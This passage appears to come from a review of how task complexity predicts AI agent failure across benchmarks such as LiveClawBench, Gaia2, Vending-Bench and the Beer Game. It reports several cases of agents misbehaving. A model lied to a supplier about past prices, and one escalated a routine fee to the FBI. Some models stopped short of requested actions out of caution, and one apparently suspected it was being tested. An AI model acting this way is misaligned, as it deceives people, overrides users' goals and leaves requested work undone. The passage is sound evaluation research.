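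The first steps of a run seem to provide little of the missing information. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested several monitors that try to predict failure from an agent's first few steps, including some that use the model's internal activity. Within a task, their AUCs were mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. On the Llama runs, AUC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. On runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at about 0.50. The failures of stronger models were generally harder to predict, which suggests that much of the remaining variation in outcomes is close to unpredictable, at least with the methods tried so far.

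Task-level information was still useful for deciding which tasks to attempt. With a budget of 2 million tokens, an agent solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn and 162 when they were selected by token use and by how often a different model had solved them. Adding an early monitor to stop failing runs didn't help in the experiments that included one. A complexity score could also help select new tasks if it predicted success well enough, though the selection above used another model's results, not ratings.

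The same study shows how well an ad hoc difficulty label can predict results. On LiveClawBench, a benchmark of 134 tasks in ten domains, agents failed 31% of runs in the easiest of three difficulty tiers, 71% in the middle tier and 96% in the hardest. Predictions based on tier and domain together had an AUC of 0.826, compared with 0.568 for predictions based only on which model was running. About 70% of the variance in results was between combinations of model and task, which left a lot for a task-level predictor to explain. Different benchmarks can't be compared directly, but 0.826 is in the same range as the fifteen ratings reached on coding tasks. This makes the missing comparison between those ratings and difficulty labels more serious, because the labels might have done just as well.

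### Which of Wood's dimensions have been tested

The ratings overlap with Wood's model mainly in how much work a task involves.

| Wood's dimension | Closest coding ratings | Closest scales for questions | Separate test on agent tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of acts | solution complexity, codebase scope, fix localization | volume | no |
| Number of information cues | none | attention and scan, identifying relevant information | no |
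| Dependencies between acts | part of solution complexity | none | no |
| Changes during the task | none | none | no |

Even where the ratings overlap with human task taxonomies, they match only loosely. A coding task can get 4 out of 5 for solution complexity because it needs several interdependent fixes, which involves coordinative complexity, or because it needs a change to an algorithm, which may be a single difficult act. If the rating predicts failure, we can't tell which of the two was responsible.

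Ge and colleagues did extract a rating closer to coordinative complexity, called change blast radius, which runs from an isolated change to one that affects the entire codebase. They left it out of their standard fifteen ratings. Another of their extra ratings, dependency complexity, sounds even closer but refers to the software packages a project needs.

Many of the ratings, such as domain knowledge, atypicality, hints in the description and the difficulty of checking a solution, have no counterpart in Wood's model. Some of them resemble Liu and Li's dimensions of novelty and ambiguity, or METR's point for tasks with no answer checker. A fair test of Wood's model would therefore need to check whether counts of acts, cues and dependencies predict failure on hidden tasks, and whether they still improve the prediction once the formula includes ratings like these.

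Dynamic complexity is the largest omission. GSO tasks and SWE-bench codebases change only through the agent's own edits, so those benchmarks couldn't have tested it, and neither could the text-only questions. Some of the 17 benchmarks in the larger collection include live websites or simulated colleagues, but the features Krsteski and Meyer used don't record whether anything changes while the agent works. None of these predictors would account for the possibility that the Madrid fare rises halfway through the task.

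## Changes during the task: LiveClawBench

*LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) has tags for changes like the rising fare. It tests models in OpenClaw, a scaffold that gives a model a browser, files, lasting memory and reusable skills so that it can work as a personal assistant. Its 134 cases run on 22 simulated services such as email, a calendar and online shops. Most are ordinary jobs, like buying a washing machine or claiming compensation for a cancelled flight. Twelve test whether the agent does harm while doing the task, for instance by leaking private information.

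Long and colleagues tag each case with the factors that should make it hard. The six possible tags fall on three axes: the environment, the cognitive demand on the agent, and adaptation during the task.

| Factor | Axis | Example in the flight task | Closest match in Wood's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-service dependency | environment | the agent needs the route from the email to search the booking site | coordinative complexity |
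| Contaminated initial state | environment | the calendar already shows the wrong time for the meeting | component complexity, since diagnosis and repair are extra acts |
| Unstated goals | cognitive demand | the user doesn't mention that Marta needs the new arrival time | none |
| Maintaining knowledge | cognitive demand | a new passport number has to go into every saved traveller profile | coordinative complexity |
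| Disturbance | adaptation | the fare rises to £290 at the payment page | dynamic complexity |
| Checking results after a change | adaptation | the seat sells out during payment, so the agent has to check that it has a ticket | dynamic complexity, plus an act of checking |

Wood's model does not account for unstated goals because it derives the required acts from the task's products. If the user only says "sort out my trip", an analyst must first decide whether telling Marta is part of the task, and two analysts could reasonably disagree. Liu and Li's ambiguity dimension and the point METR gives for implicit requirements come closer to covering unstated goals.

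The tags are cruder than Wood's counts in another way, because they record only whether a factor is present. In two cases from the first release of the benchmark, the agent has to repair a web project that won't build, and both cases have the tag for a contaminated initial state. Long and colleagues rated one easy and the other hard, because the second has worse conflicts between software packages and requires the agent to check the repaired site in a browser. Counting the acts each case requires would distinguish them.

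### Results for 17 models

LiveClawBench scores each case by checking the final state of the services and files against a list of weighted items. An agent can therefore get partial credit and take any route to the result. Kimi K2.7 Code had the highest average of the 17 models, 76.0 out of 100, followed by GLM-5.1 with 74.7 and GPT-5.5 with 74.5. Qwen3.5-27B came last with 31.6.

Average scores were 11.6 points lower on cases with cross-service dependency, 17.4 lower with unstated goals, 17.0 lower with disturbances and 20.6 lower when the agent had to check results after a change. If these figures are right, change during the task lowers agents' scores more than dependencies between services do.

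Long and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's scores is explained by the factors and how much by the task's domain, such as shopping or coding. They split the models into three tiers by average score.

| Tier | Explained by domain | Explained by factors | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five models | 9.6% | 18.6% | 71.8% |
| Next six | 12.9% | 21.1% | 66.0% |
| Bottom six | 17.7% | 16.1% | 66.2% |

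Domain and factors overlap. In the first release, for example, 8 of the 11 shopping cases counted as having unstated goals. Long and colleagues divide the overlap using Shapley values, which give each predictor the average of what it explains alone and what it adds to the other. Suppose domain alone explained 15% of the variance, the factors alone explained 24%, and both together explained 28.2%. Domain would get (15 + 4.2) / 2 = 9.6%, and the factors would get (24 + 13.2) / 2 = 18.6%.

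Long and colleagues conclude that weaker models still lack basic competence in some domains, while stronger models differ in how they handle complexity. This is plausible, but the shares of variance explained were calculated on the same scores used to fit the regressions, which favours whichever predictor has more terms. If the regressions had a term for each of the ten domains and six factors, meaningless domain labels would explain about 7% of the variance in 134 scores by chance, and meaningless factors about 4.5%. Correcting for this would widen the factors' lead among the strongest models and roughly erase the domain's lead among the weakest, so the stronger predictor may not actually change between weak and strong models.

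Some of the unexplained variance is luck. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fully solved 67.9% of the cases at least once in three attempts but only 32.8% all three times, so its results were mixed on about 35% of cases.

### Factors against difficulty labels

LiveClawBench also labels its cases easy, medium or hard. For the first release, Long and colleagues based these labels on how many environments a case involved and how long it was. The current labels come from the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is also one of the 17 models tested.

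The labels also predict other models' scores well. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, averaged 93.1 on easy cases, 56.6 on medium ones and 10.2 on hard ones. The published pass rates imply 69 easy, 46 medium and 19 hard cases. Because scores range from 0 to 100, these counts and averages imply that the labels explain at least 39% of the variance in Claude Opus 4.8's scores. Factors and domain together explain an average of 34% of the variance for models in its tier.

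So three labels based on one model's results seem to fit another model's results better than six factors and ten domains do. This is a poor result for the factors as predictors, but the comparison is uneven. A designer can assign the factors before any agent runs, whereas the labels could be assigned only after DeepSeek-V4-Pro had attempted every case. Hackman's objection also applies to the labels.

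This also affects how to interpret the AUC of 0.826 that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues obtained on LiveClawBench using difficulty tier and domain. If their tiers were these labels, their result shows that one model's past scores help predict other models' results, but it gives little evidence about labels that benchmark designers set by judgement.

### How reliable are the drops?

Long and colleagues note that fewer cases have the two tags for change, which makes the largest drops the least certain. Claude Opus 4.8's scores have a standard deviation of at least 29 points across cases. With ten cases that varied this much, the standard error of the average would be about 9 points, roughly half the size of the drops. Testing 17 models doesn't solve this problem, because they all attempted the same few cases.

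Factors also occur together. In the flight compensation case, the agent has to find out from the user's email whether bad weather cancelled a flight, look up the rules for claims, collect the information they require and send the claim. This combines cross-service dependency with unstated goals, since the user doesn't list what the claim needs. In one run, the agent left out some of the required information. In another, it read the rules, decided that the user hadn't supplied enough information, and never sent the claim. Either factor could have caused these failures.

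Overlap like this can inflate the drops. Suppose cross-service dependency lowers scores by 5 points and unstated goals lower them by 15, and half of the cases with the first factor also have the second. Cases with cross-service dependency would then score an average of 12.5 points lower than cases with no factors, and 7.5 of those points would be due to unstated goals.

Controlled pairs, which are two versions of a case that differ in one factor, avoid the problem. The first release has five. For instance, one version of a shopping case tells the agent which washing machine to buy, while the other puts the specification in an email. The difference in score between the two would be much better evidence of that factor's effect than a comparison of unrelated cases. But none of the five pairs adds a change during the task, because the first release has no cases with changes.

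Long and colleagues also report that the effects of the factors compound. Between cases with no factors and cases with two, average scores fell from 83 to 62 for the top tier, from 79 to 55 for the middle tier, and from 61 to 43 for the bottom tier. This doesn't show that the factors make each other worse, because scores would also fall like this if each factor lowered them by the same amount with or without the other.

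### Failures that leave little trace

The action logs of the strongest models suggest that the factors cause different kinds of failure. When a task involved several services or a contaminated initial state, agents took more steps, so they had apparently noticed the extra work. When something changed during the task, they often kept going without checking the new state of the environment.

Unstated goals caused one of the largest drops in score, yet the logs looked much like those from cases with no factors. The agent carries out a sensible plan for an incomplete goal. In the flight task, it might book a good flight, correct the calendar and stop, while Marta still expects the user at the old time. The log would contain no errors, loops or unusual detours. A complexity score based on logs, like the step counts in Wang and colleagues' survey, could therefore be low for a case that agents often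 fail.

Long and colleagues then compared behaviour with average scores across the models:

| Behaviour | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Longest run of calls to the same tool, as a share of all calls | −0.58 |
| Planning steps | +0.48 |
| Tool calls per step | +0.40 |
| Share of edits made without first reading the file | −0.37 |
| Share of errors after which the agent changed its approach | +0.36 |
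| Share of edits followed soon afterwards by a read or a test | +0.35 |

With 17 models, a correlation has to be about 0.48 or stronger to be significant at the usual 5% level, so only the first clearly is. Even its measure is flawed, because an agent that calls one tool twice and gives up gets the maximum value without really being stuck in a loop.

Some low scores come from caution. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes gathered the evidence and identified the right action, but stopped before sending an email or submitting a form. Long and colleagues attribute this to training for safe behaviour. Stopping early lowers the score whenever the user's request requires the final action, and counting a task's acts, cues or dependencies would not predict which models stop.

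### Gaia2: events that arrive while the agent works

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses many more tasks to test how agents handle change. It simulates a phone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar, messaging and a cab service. The clock runs while the model is generating its next action, so a message can arrive or a deadline can pass before the agent acts. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind the benchmark, contrasts this with Vending-Bench, where time advances only when the agent acts and new events arrive in one batch each simulated morning.

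The 800 main scenarios fall into five equal categories:

- Execution requires a series of changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger.
- Search requires information from several places, such as the city where most of the user's friends live.
- Ambiguity includes requests that are unclear, contradictory or impossible, where the agent should ask for clarification.
- Adaptability requires the agent to respond to events during the task.
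- Time requires it to act at the right moment, for example by ordering a cab if no colleague has replied within three minutes.

The conference slides for *Gaia2* give an example of an Adaptability scenario. The user asks the agent to schedule a call with Kaitlyn for 9 a.m. tomorrow and one with Adelaide for 8 a.m. on Friday, and to email them the details. The user also explains what to do if either of them cancels or reschedules. Adelaide then cancels, and Kaitlyn moves to 9 a.m. on Friday. The agent has to remove the old events, check for a conflict, and update the calendar and the people involved. (Some of these events are replies to the agent's own messages, so the category mixes external change with feedback.)

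The agent can look things up any number of times, but its changes are scored strictly. According to *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses *Gaia2* to train agents, a run succeeds only if the agent matches every action in the reference solution. Each match must also come within a set time of the events it depends on. A language model judges the flexible parts, such as the wording of an email. The automatic checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs.

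### Better models, but little progress on adapting

As of June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* had no entries later than September 2025. The newest scores come from *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), which ran five models in each of three scaffolds: Claude Code, Codex and Hermes. The table compares some of its results with two from the original paper.

| Model and scaffold | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time |
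|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with high reasoning, original scaffold | 69.2% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, original scaffold | 57.9% | 59.8% | 24.2% | 38.1% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 81.9% | 92.5% | 73.8% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Codex | 78.1% | 86.9% | 56.9% | 28.8% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek Flash Vision, Codex | 86.9% | 94.4% | 57.5% | 33.1% | 34.4% |

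Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code scored much higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in four categories, including Ambiguity, where it led by almost 50 points, but it scored no higher on Adaptability. Its Adaptability score of 37.5% was the best of the 15 combinations that Jung and colleagues tested, while Claude Sonnet 4 had reached 42.1% with extended thinking in 2025.

METR found that agents improved at about the same rate on messy and clean tasks. The *Gaia2* scores suggest that this kind of messiness may be an exception. The comparison is imperfect because the scaffolds differ and Jung and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of 2026.

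Adaptability scenarios could also be harder simply because they are longer, since an agent must get every round right. The scenario with Kaitlyn and Adelaide has about three rounds: the original request and the two replies. If each round were as hard as an average Execution scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code would succeed at all three about 55% of the time. Success would fall to 37% only with five such rounds. So length probably explains some of the gap between Execution and Adaptability, but not all of it unless the typical Adaptability scenario is longer than this example.

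*Gaia2* also has a set of 160 scenarios to which Froger and colleagues added disturbances, such as random tool failures and spam emails. GPT-5 succeeded at 35.4% of these and Claude Sonnet 4 at 27.7%, compared with averages of 48.2% and 37.6% across the five main categories. If the 160 scenarios are a balanced sample of the categories, the disturbances lowered each model's success rate by 10 to 13 percentage points. A spam email doesn't change any required act, cue or dependency, so it doesn't add to Wood's dynamic complexity if the analyst measures only changes in those counts. But the published scores don't separate the effects of spam and tool failures, so much of the drop may come from the tool failures.

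### Too slow or unable?

GPT-5 scored 0% on Time mostly because it responded slowly. When Froger and colleagues reran these scenarios in a mode where thinking takes no simulated time, GPT-5's score rose to 34.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The required acts and deadlines were the same in both modes, so only the difficulty had changed.

More reasoning even made GPT-5 worse at the Time tasks. At the minimal, low and high reasoning settings, it scored 5.2%, 2.3% and 0.0% on Time, but 31.9%, 52.7% and 69.2% on Execution. A single difficulty scale can't represent both trends, so an evaluator would need to compare each task's deadline with the agent's response time.

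Success rates also varied with the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded at 28.1% of Time scenarios in Claude Code, 29.4% in Hermes and 13.8% in Codex. Jung and colleagues point out that these scores depend partly on how quickly each scaffold and model server responds.

A scaffold can also delay notifications of a change. In one Adaptability scenario, four events occurred within 1.2 seconds. Claude Code began work on the first, and the other three waited in a queue until it reached the end of a step. Overall, 36% of notifications arrived while Claude Code was mid-turn. If an agent acts on old information during a turn, the scaffold may not have delivered the notification yet, so the agent hasn't necessarily ignored the change.

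Neither benchmark isolates the effect of change, but *Gaia2* would make it fairly easy to do so because each scenario is a graph of events. Two versions of a scenario could require the same work and differ only in when the agent gets the information. In one version, the calls would already be in the calendar, and Adelaide's cancellation and Kaitlyn's new time would be waiting in the inbox at the start. In the other, those two replies would arrive while the agent was working. Any difference in success would then come from the timing of the change and not from the number of acts. Deleting the replies would be a less fair comparison, because it would also remove the work of responding to them and so shorten the task.

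## Tasks that react to the agent: feedback and delay in simulated worlds

Most of the changes in the last section, like the rising fare, came from outside. In many jobs, though, the situation changes mainly because of what the agent did earlier. For example, a shop manager who cuts a price sells more and has to reorder sooner. This effect is called feedback, and it is often delayed.

Feedback makes all the counts of acts described so far hard to apply, because they depend on an analyst listing the required acts before the work starts. That works reasonably well for the flight to Madrid. But a manager who ordered too much last month should order nothing this week, while one who ordered too little should order a lot, so there is no single list to count. Even with only three order sizes to choose from, 13 weekly orders could follow 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, different paths.

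An analyst could still score the complexity of the best path. But that path is often very simple, because a good manager may place the same order every week. The score would then describe a situation that only good managers face.

### The same shop with a three-week delay

Suppose an AI agent manages a shop's stock of coffee. Every Monday it counts the bags on the shelf and orders the difference between that count and its target of 40. Customers have been buying 10 bags a week, so the agent has been counting 30 bags each Monday and ordering 10. Starting in week 1, customers want 15 bags a week.

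The task has three acts. Counting the stock needs one cue, working out the order needs two (the stock and the target), and placing the order needs one (the quantity). There are two dependencies, so with the usual weights Wood's total is 4 + 2 × 2 = 8.

If the coffee arrives immediately, the rule works perfectly. If each order arrives three weeks later, just before the Monday count, the same rule goes badly wrong:

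| Week | Order, immediate delivery | Monday stock, three-week delay | Order, three-week delay | Bags customers wanted but couldn't buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 7 | 15 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 15 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 15 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
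| 11 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| 12 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| 13 | 15 | 0 | 40 | 15 |

In week 4, the agent orders 25 bags to fill a gap on the shelf, though 35 are already on their way. From week 2 to week 6, it orders 105 bags while customers buy 75. It then stops ordering for three weeks and runs out. The swings keep growing, and by week 17 the shop has 65 bags, more than four weeks' sales. Customer demand changed only once, so the agent's orders caused the swings that followed.

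The agent can fix this by also counting the bags on order. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017) gives the best rule for a closely related game, which is to order enough that the stock on hand plus the stock on order, minus any unfilled customer orders, reaches a fixed level. If that level is 60 bags, the agent orders 10 in week 1 and 15 every week after, and fills every customer order.

An analyst who knew this rule would add one cue for the delayed version, raising Wood's total from 8 to 9. This one-point increase hardly reflects the difference between a shop that runs smoothly and one that alternates between empty and overstocked. The analyst would also have to solve the problem before scoring it.

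### People in simulated towns, fires and supply chains

Psychologists have studied people in tasks like this for decades. Dietrich Dörner asked 48 people to act for ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town with about 2,000 linked variables. Results varied widely, and people who did badly tended to jump from one topic to another or fixate on a single small problem. Intelligence test scores didn't predict who would do well, but a 2015 meta-analysis by Matthias Stadler and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.43 between intelligence and performance in such tasks. Each of Dörner's participants ran the town only once, so one early mistake could affect the whole result.

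Berndt Brehmer used smaller tasks, including one in which people directed simulated firefighting units. People performed worse when reports from the units were delayed, and they did little to compensate. Joachim Funke gained more control over the task by building systems from a few equations, which let him choose the number of variables and the links between them. His systems were generally harder to control when actions had side effects or variables changed on their own.

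The closest match to the coffee shop is John Sterman's work with the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next one up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers want, and goods take weeks to arrive. In Sterman's 1989 study, teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a good ordering rule, largely because players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman and Ernst Diehl later varied the delay and the strength of the feedback in a stock-keeping task, and people fell further behind the best possible performance as either one increased.

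This failure seems much more stable than Dörner's finding about intelligence. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that students and experienced managers get similar results in the Beer Game. In a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue, described in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), letting players see one another's stock reduced the swings in orders but didn't remove them.

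### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow used two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, to explain accidents in systems such as nuclear plants. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little slack to stop and recover. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with both properties will sometimes have serious accidents whatever their operators do.

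Coupling describes how much time there is to correct a mistake, which Wood's model leaves out. But Perrow placed industries on a chart largely by judgement, and critics such as Andrew Hopkins have objected that coupling and interactive complexity lack clear measurement criteria. This lack of criteria matters even more for prediction, because unexpected interactions are much harder to count in advance than to find after an accident.

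### Vending-Bench: failure over a late delivery

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It emails wholesalers to order goods, which arrive a few days later, and then has a second agent move them from storage to the machine. It also sets prices and collects the cash. Each decision is simple, but a run can last 2,000 messages.

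Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 across five runs. A person who played once for five hours reached $844. But Claude's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with, and every model had runs that went wrong.

The usual cause was the agent's assumption that goods had arrived by the morning of the supplier's expected delivery date. They sometimes came later that day, so the attempt to restock the machine failed. The agent only had to wait or check again. Instead, in one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had collapsed, announced its closure, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. In another run, o3-mini stopped calling tools correctly and spent about 1,300 messages unable to act.

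These agents treated an ordinary delay as a disaster, rather than over-ordering like the coffee agent. Perrow would probably have called this business loosely coupled, since a day without restocking costs little. Neither the tightness of the coupling nor the number of required acts would have predicted such failures.

Backlund and Petersson considered whether the agents failed because they ran out of memory. Each agent could see only its most recent 30,000 tokens, though it could also store notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after this window filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result for window size is better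 evidence. Together, these results make it unlikely that a full memory alone explains the failures.

Agents may instead fail to use evidence that they already have. Wang and colleagues' *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 72% of 95 failed runs contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The runs involved teams of agents doing other kinds of work, and a language model annotated them, but the pattern resembles the vending machine runs, where the storage inventory would have shown that the goods hadn't arrived.

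### A full year, and then twenty machines

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and scores the agent on its final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the original *Vending-Bench*.

Newer models do much better. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported an average of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. The earlier Grok 4.3 had made $35. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. A good strategy could make almost four times as much, about $63,000 a year, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited in Sherwood News' *gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning*.

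The reasons for low scores also seem to have changed. Andon Labs notes that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding low prices. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th with $9,628. 新智元 reports that the model suspected it was being tested, placed orders too small for wholesale discounts, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It also had trouble keeping track of things. Most of these problems involve buying rather than feedback or delay.

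Dishonesty also affects the scores. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid its old supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were the real prices. A model that refuses to lie may therefore earn less even if it manages its stock equally well.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of stock management because it compares models with a fixed ordering rule. An agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It chooses from 1,372 products, which take three days to reach a shared warehouse. Each visit to move products from there to a machine costs 35 yuan. The rule forecasts demand from the past 30 days and allows for delivery time and orders that haven't arrived.

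| | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Product selection (higher is better) | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.99 | 0.60% |
| Fixed rule | 211 | 1.03 | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.82 | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 0.62 | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.50 | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.66 | 0.60% |

Four of the five models did worse than the rule in every run. The rule also chose better products than any of the models, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from its handling of the delay. The result therefore doesn't show that the four models neglected orders in transit, as people do in the Beer Game.

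Individual runs show some clearer signs of trouble with feedback and delay. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites while an order was still in transit. It had read that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total, but the warehouse didn't have enough of the products it requested, and all 49 requests failed. In another run, the model bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month. The bundle included a product that wasn't selling, and the last purchase added 80 units of it to the 2,158 already in the warehouse.

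GLM-5.3-Flash corrected a mistake but didn't learn from it. On day 163 it tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when only three units remained. It then sent those three to one site. On day 168 it made the same four impossible requests and the same correction. If an evaluation recorded only whether the agent recovered, both days would count as successes.

More experience didn't reliably make the agents' assets grow faster. In 13 of the 15 runs, daily growth was slower late in the run than early on. Shi and colleagues caution that conditions in the simulation had also changed by then, so this doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn. All the runs also took place in the same simulated world.

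Andon Labs has since moved from simulations to real businesses. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists ventures such as Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Three days is too short to judge a business. An evaluation of delayed effects has to run for longer than the delays, or an agent that spends almost nothing can look better than one whose spending might have paid off later.

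### Language models in the Beer Game

Long and colleagues gave all four roles in the Beer Game to language models and compared the models with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Without special help, the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower than the students', and GPT-5 mini's were 33% lower. The older GPT-4o mini had roughly double the students' costs.

These averages hide large differences between runs. Long and colleagues ran each model 30 times for 25 simulated weeks, with the same customer demand each time:

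| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders were nearly the same in every run, while the distributor's and factory's orders varied much more. The differences between runs also grew as the game went on. A slightly large order changes the stock and the deliveries in transit, which affects the next order and then the supplier. The coffee agent's small error grew in the same way, but here an error can pass through four agents.

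To test whether the randomness of language models explains this, Long and colleagues had the model generate each decision 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer. The runs still varied substantially. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy and overreact to unfilled orders or neglect stock that is on its way. Asking the same model again tends to reproduce the same faulty reasoning.

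Limiting what the agents could do worked better. Giving each agent a fixed budget cut total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The budget leaves the delays and the required acts unchanged, but it stops an agent from overreacting with a huge order. Extra information helped less reliably. Data on stock in transit helped little and often made the swings worse, even though the best rule needs this data. An agent may therefore have the right cue and still fail to use it well.

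The models all faced the same delay, so the comparison between them doesn't show how much of the cost comes from it. The comparison also doesn't separate an agent's own mistakes from those of its partners. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) addresses the second problem with a version in which the language model plays one role and simple equations control the others, so any difference between runs must start with the model. Customer demand jumps from 100 to 400 units in week 2. Orders take a week to reach the supplier, and deliveries take another two.

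### Describing the system instead of the path

An analyst could extend Wood's dynamic complexity to these tasks in two ways, but neither works well. The first is to measure how much the required acts change along the best path. This would barely distinguish the two versions of the coffee shop task, since the best orders in both are 10 bags and then 15 every week. The second is to measure the changes in each agent's own run. An agent that manages the delay well would then get a low score, and one that keeps over-ordering would get a high one. The score would result from the agent's mistakes, so using it to explain them would be circular in the way Hackman described.

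It seems better to describe the system that the agent is controlling, as Funke did. For the coffee shop, the description could look like this:

| | Immediate delivery | Three-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, cues and dependencies in the original rule | 3, 4 and 2 | 3, 4 and 2 |
| Quantities that determine the right order | 1 (stock) | 3 (stock and two earlier orders) |
| Weeks before an order has any effect | 0 | 3 |
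| Unmet demand in 13 weeks under the original rule | 0 bags | 20 bags |

An evaluator can work out all of these before testing any agent. The last row measures how a simple rule performs, so strictly speaking it is a kind of difficulty, but it doesn't depend on the agents in the test. It also shows whether the delay does any harm, since a three-week delay would hardly matter if customers always bought exactly 10 bags.

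A description like this should also record whether the agent can see the important quantities, whether actions have side effects, and how easily the agent can undo a mistake. Existing models cover parts of this. *Emergence of Task Formation in Organizations* (2018) simulates companies with the NK model, in which N is the number of decisions and K is the number of other decisions that affect the value of each one. A researcher can raise K from 0 to N − 1 without adding any decisions. That would suit a shop where the best price for coffee depends on the price of tea. But K doesn't account for delay, so the model would need a separate measure of it.

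Wood's counts would still be useful for the work within each week, such as finding the stock figure and filling in the order form. The system description would cover how one week affects the next. This description is easiest to write for simulations, where the designer knows the equations. For a real business, the evaluator would have to estimate the delays and side effects, and would face much the same problem as Perrow.

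Nobody has yet shown that these features predict agents' failures better than the number of acts does, but the Beer Game could be used to test this directly. *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tests language models as stock managers, treats the delivery time as a single number, L. An evaluator could change L while keeping the instructions, tools and customers the same. If agents' costs rose much faster than those of the best rule, the delay itself would be making the task harder for them. If both rose at about the same rate, the extra cost would mostly be an unavoidable result of waiting for deliveries.

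## Tasks shared with users and other agents

In the Beer Game, an agent's costs depend on its partners' orders as well as on the delay. Other participants can make almost any task harder. In the flight task, the user may be unwilling to change planes but not have said so, and the agent can find this out only by asking. If the site holds a seat for ten minutes and the user has to approve the payment by phone, the agent must send the request when the user is free to answer. If a colleague's agent is booking a flight to the same meeting and the two travellers want to share a taxi, neither agent can choose a good flight alone.

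Wood's model covers part of the complexity of shared tasks. Asking the user is an extra act, and waiting for approval is an extra dependency. But the model doesn't represent who has which information. A task gets the same score whether one agent has all the cues or two agents have half each, unless the analyst counts the messages between them as acts.

### The same puzzle, alone and in pairs

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the cost of splitting up the information. They gave 32 kinds of puzzle to 11 models. In one condition, a model saw the whole puzzle. In the other, two copies of the model each saw part of it and exchanged messages until one of them gave an answer. Neither part was enough to solve the puzzle. The collaboration tax is the difference in average score:

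tax = score alone − score as a pair

The puzzles were designed to be easy for a single agent, so most of the loss comes from having to work together. The weakest models lost about half their score, and stronger models lost less. Every model lost most on spatial puzzles such as finding a route, less on questions about relationships, and least on puzzles with constraints to satisfy. Spatial puzzles require the two agents to agree on a frame of reference. If they number the rows of a grid from opposite ends, each can give correct directions that the other misreads.

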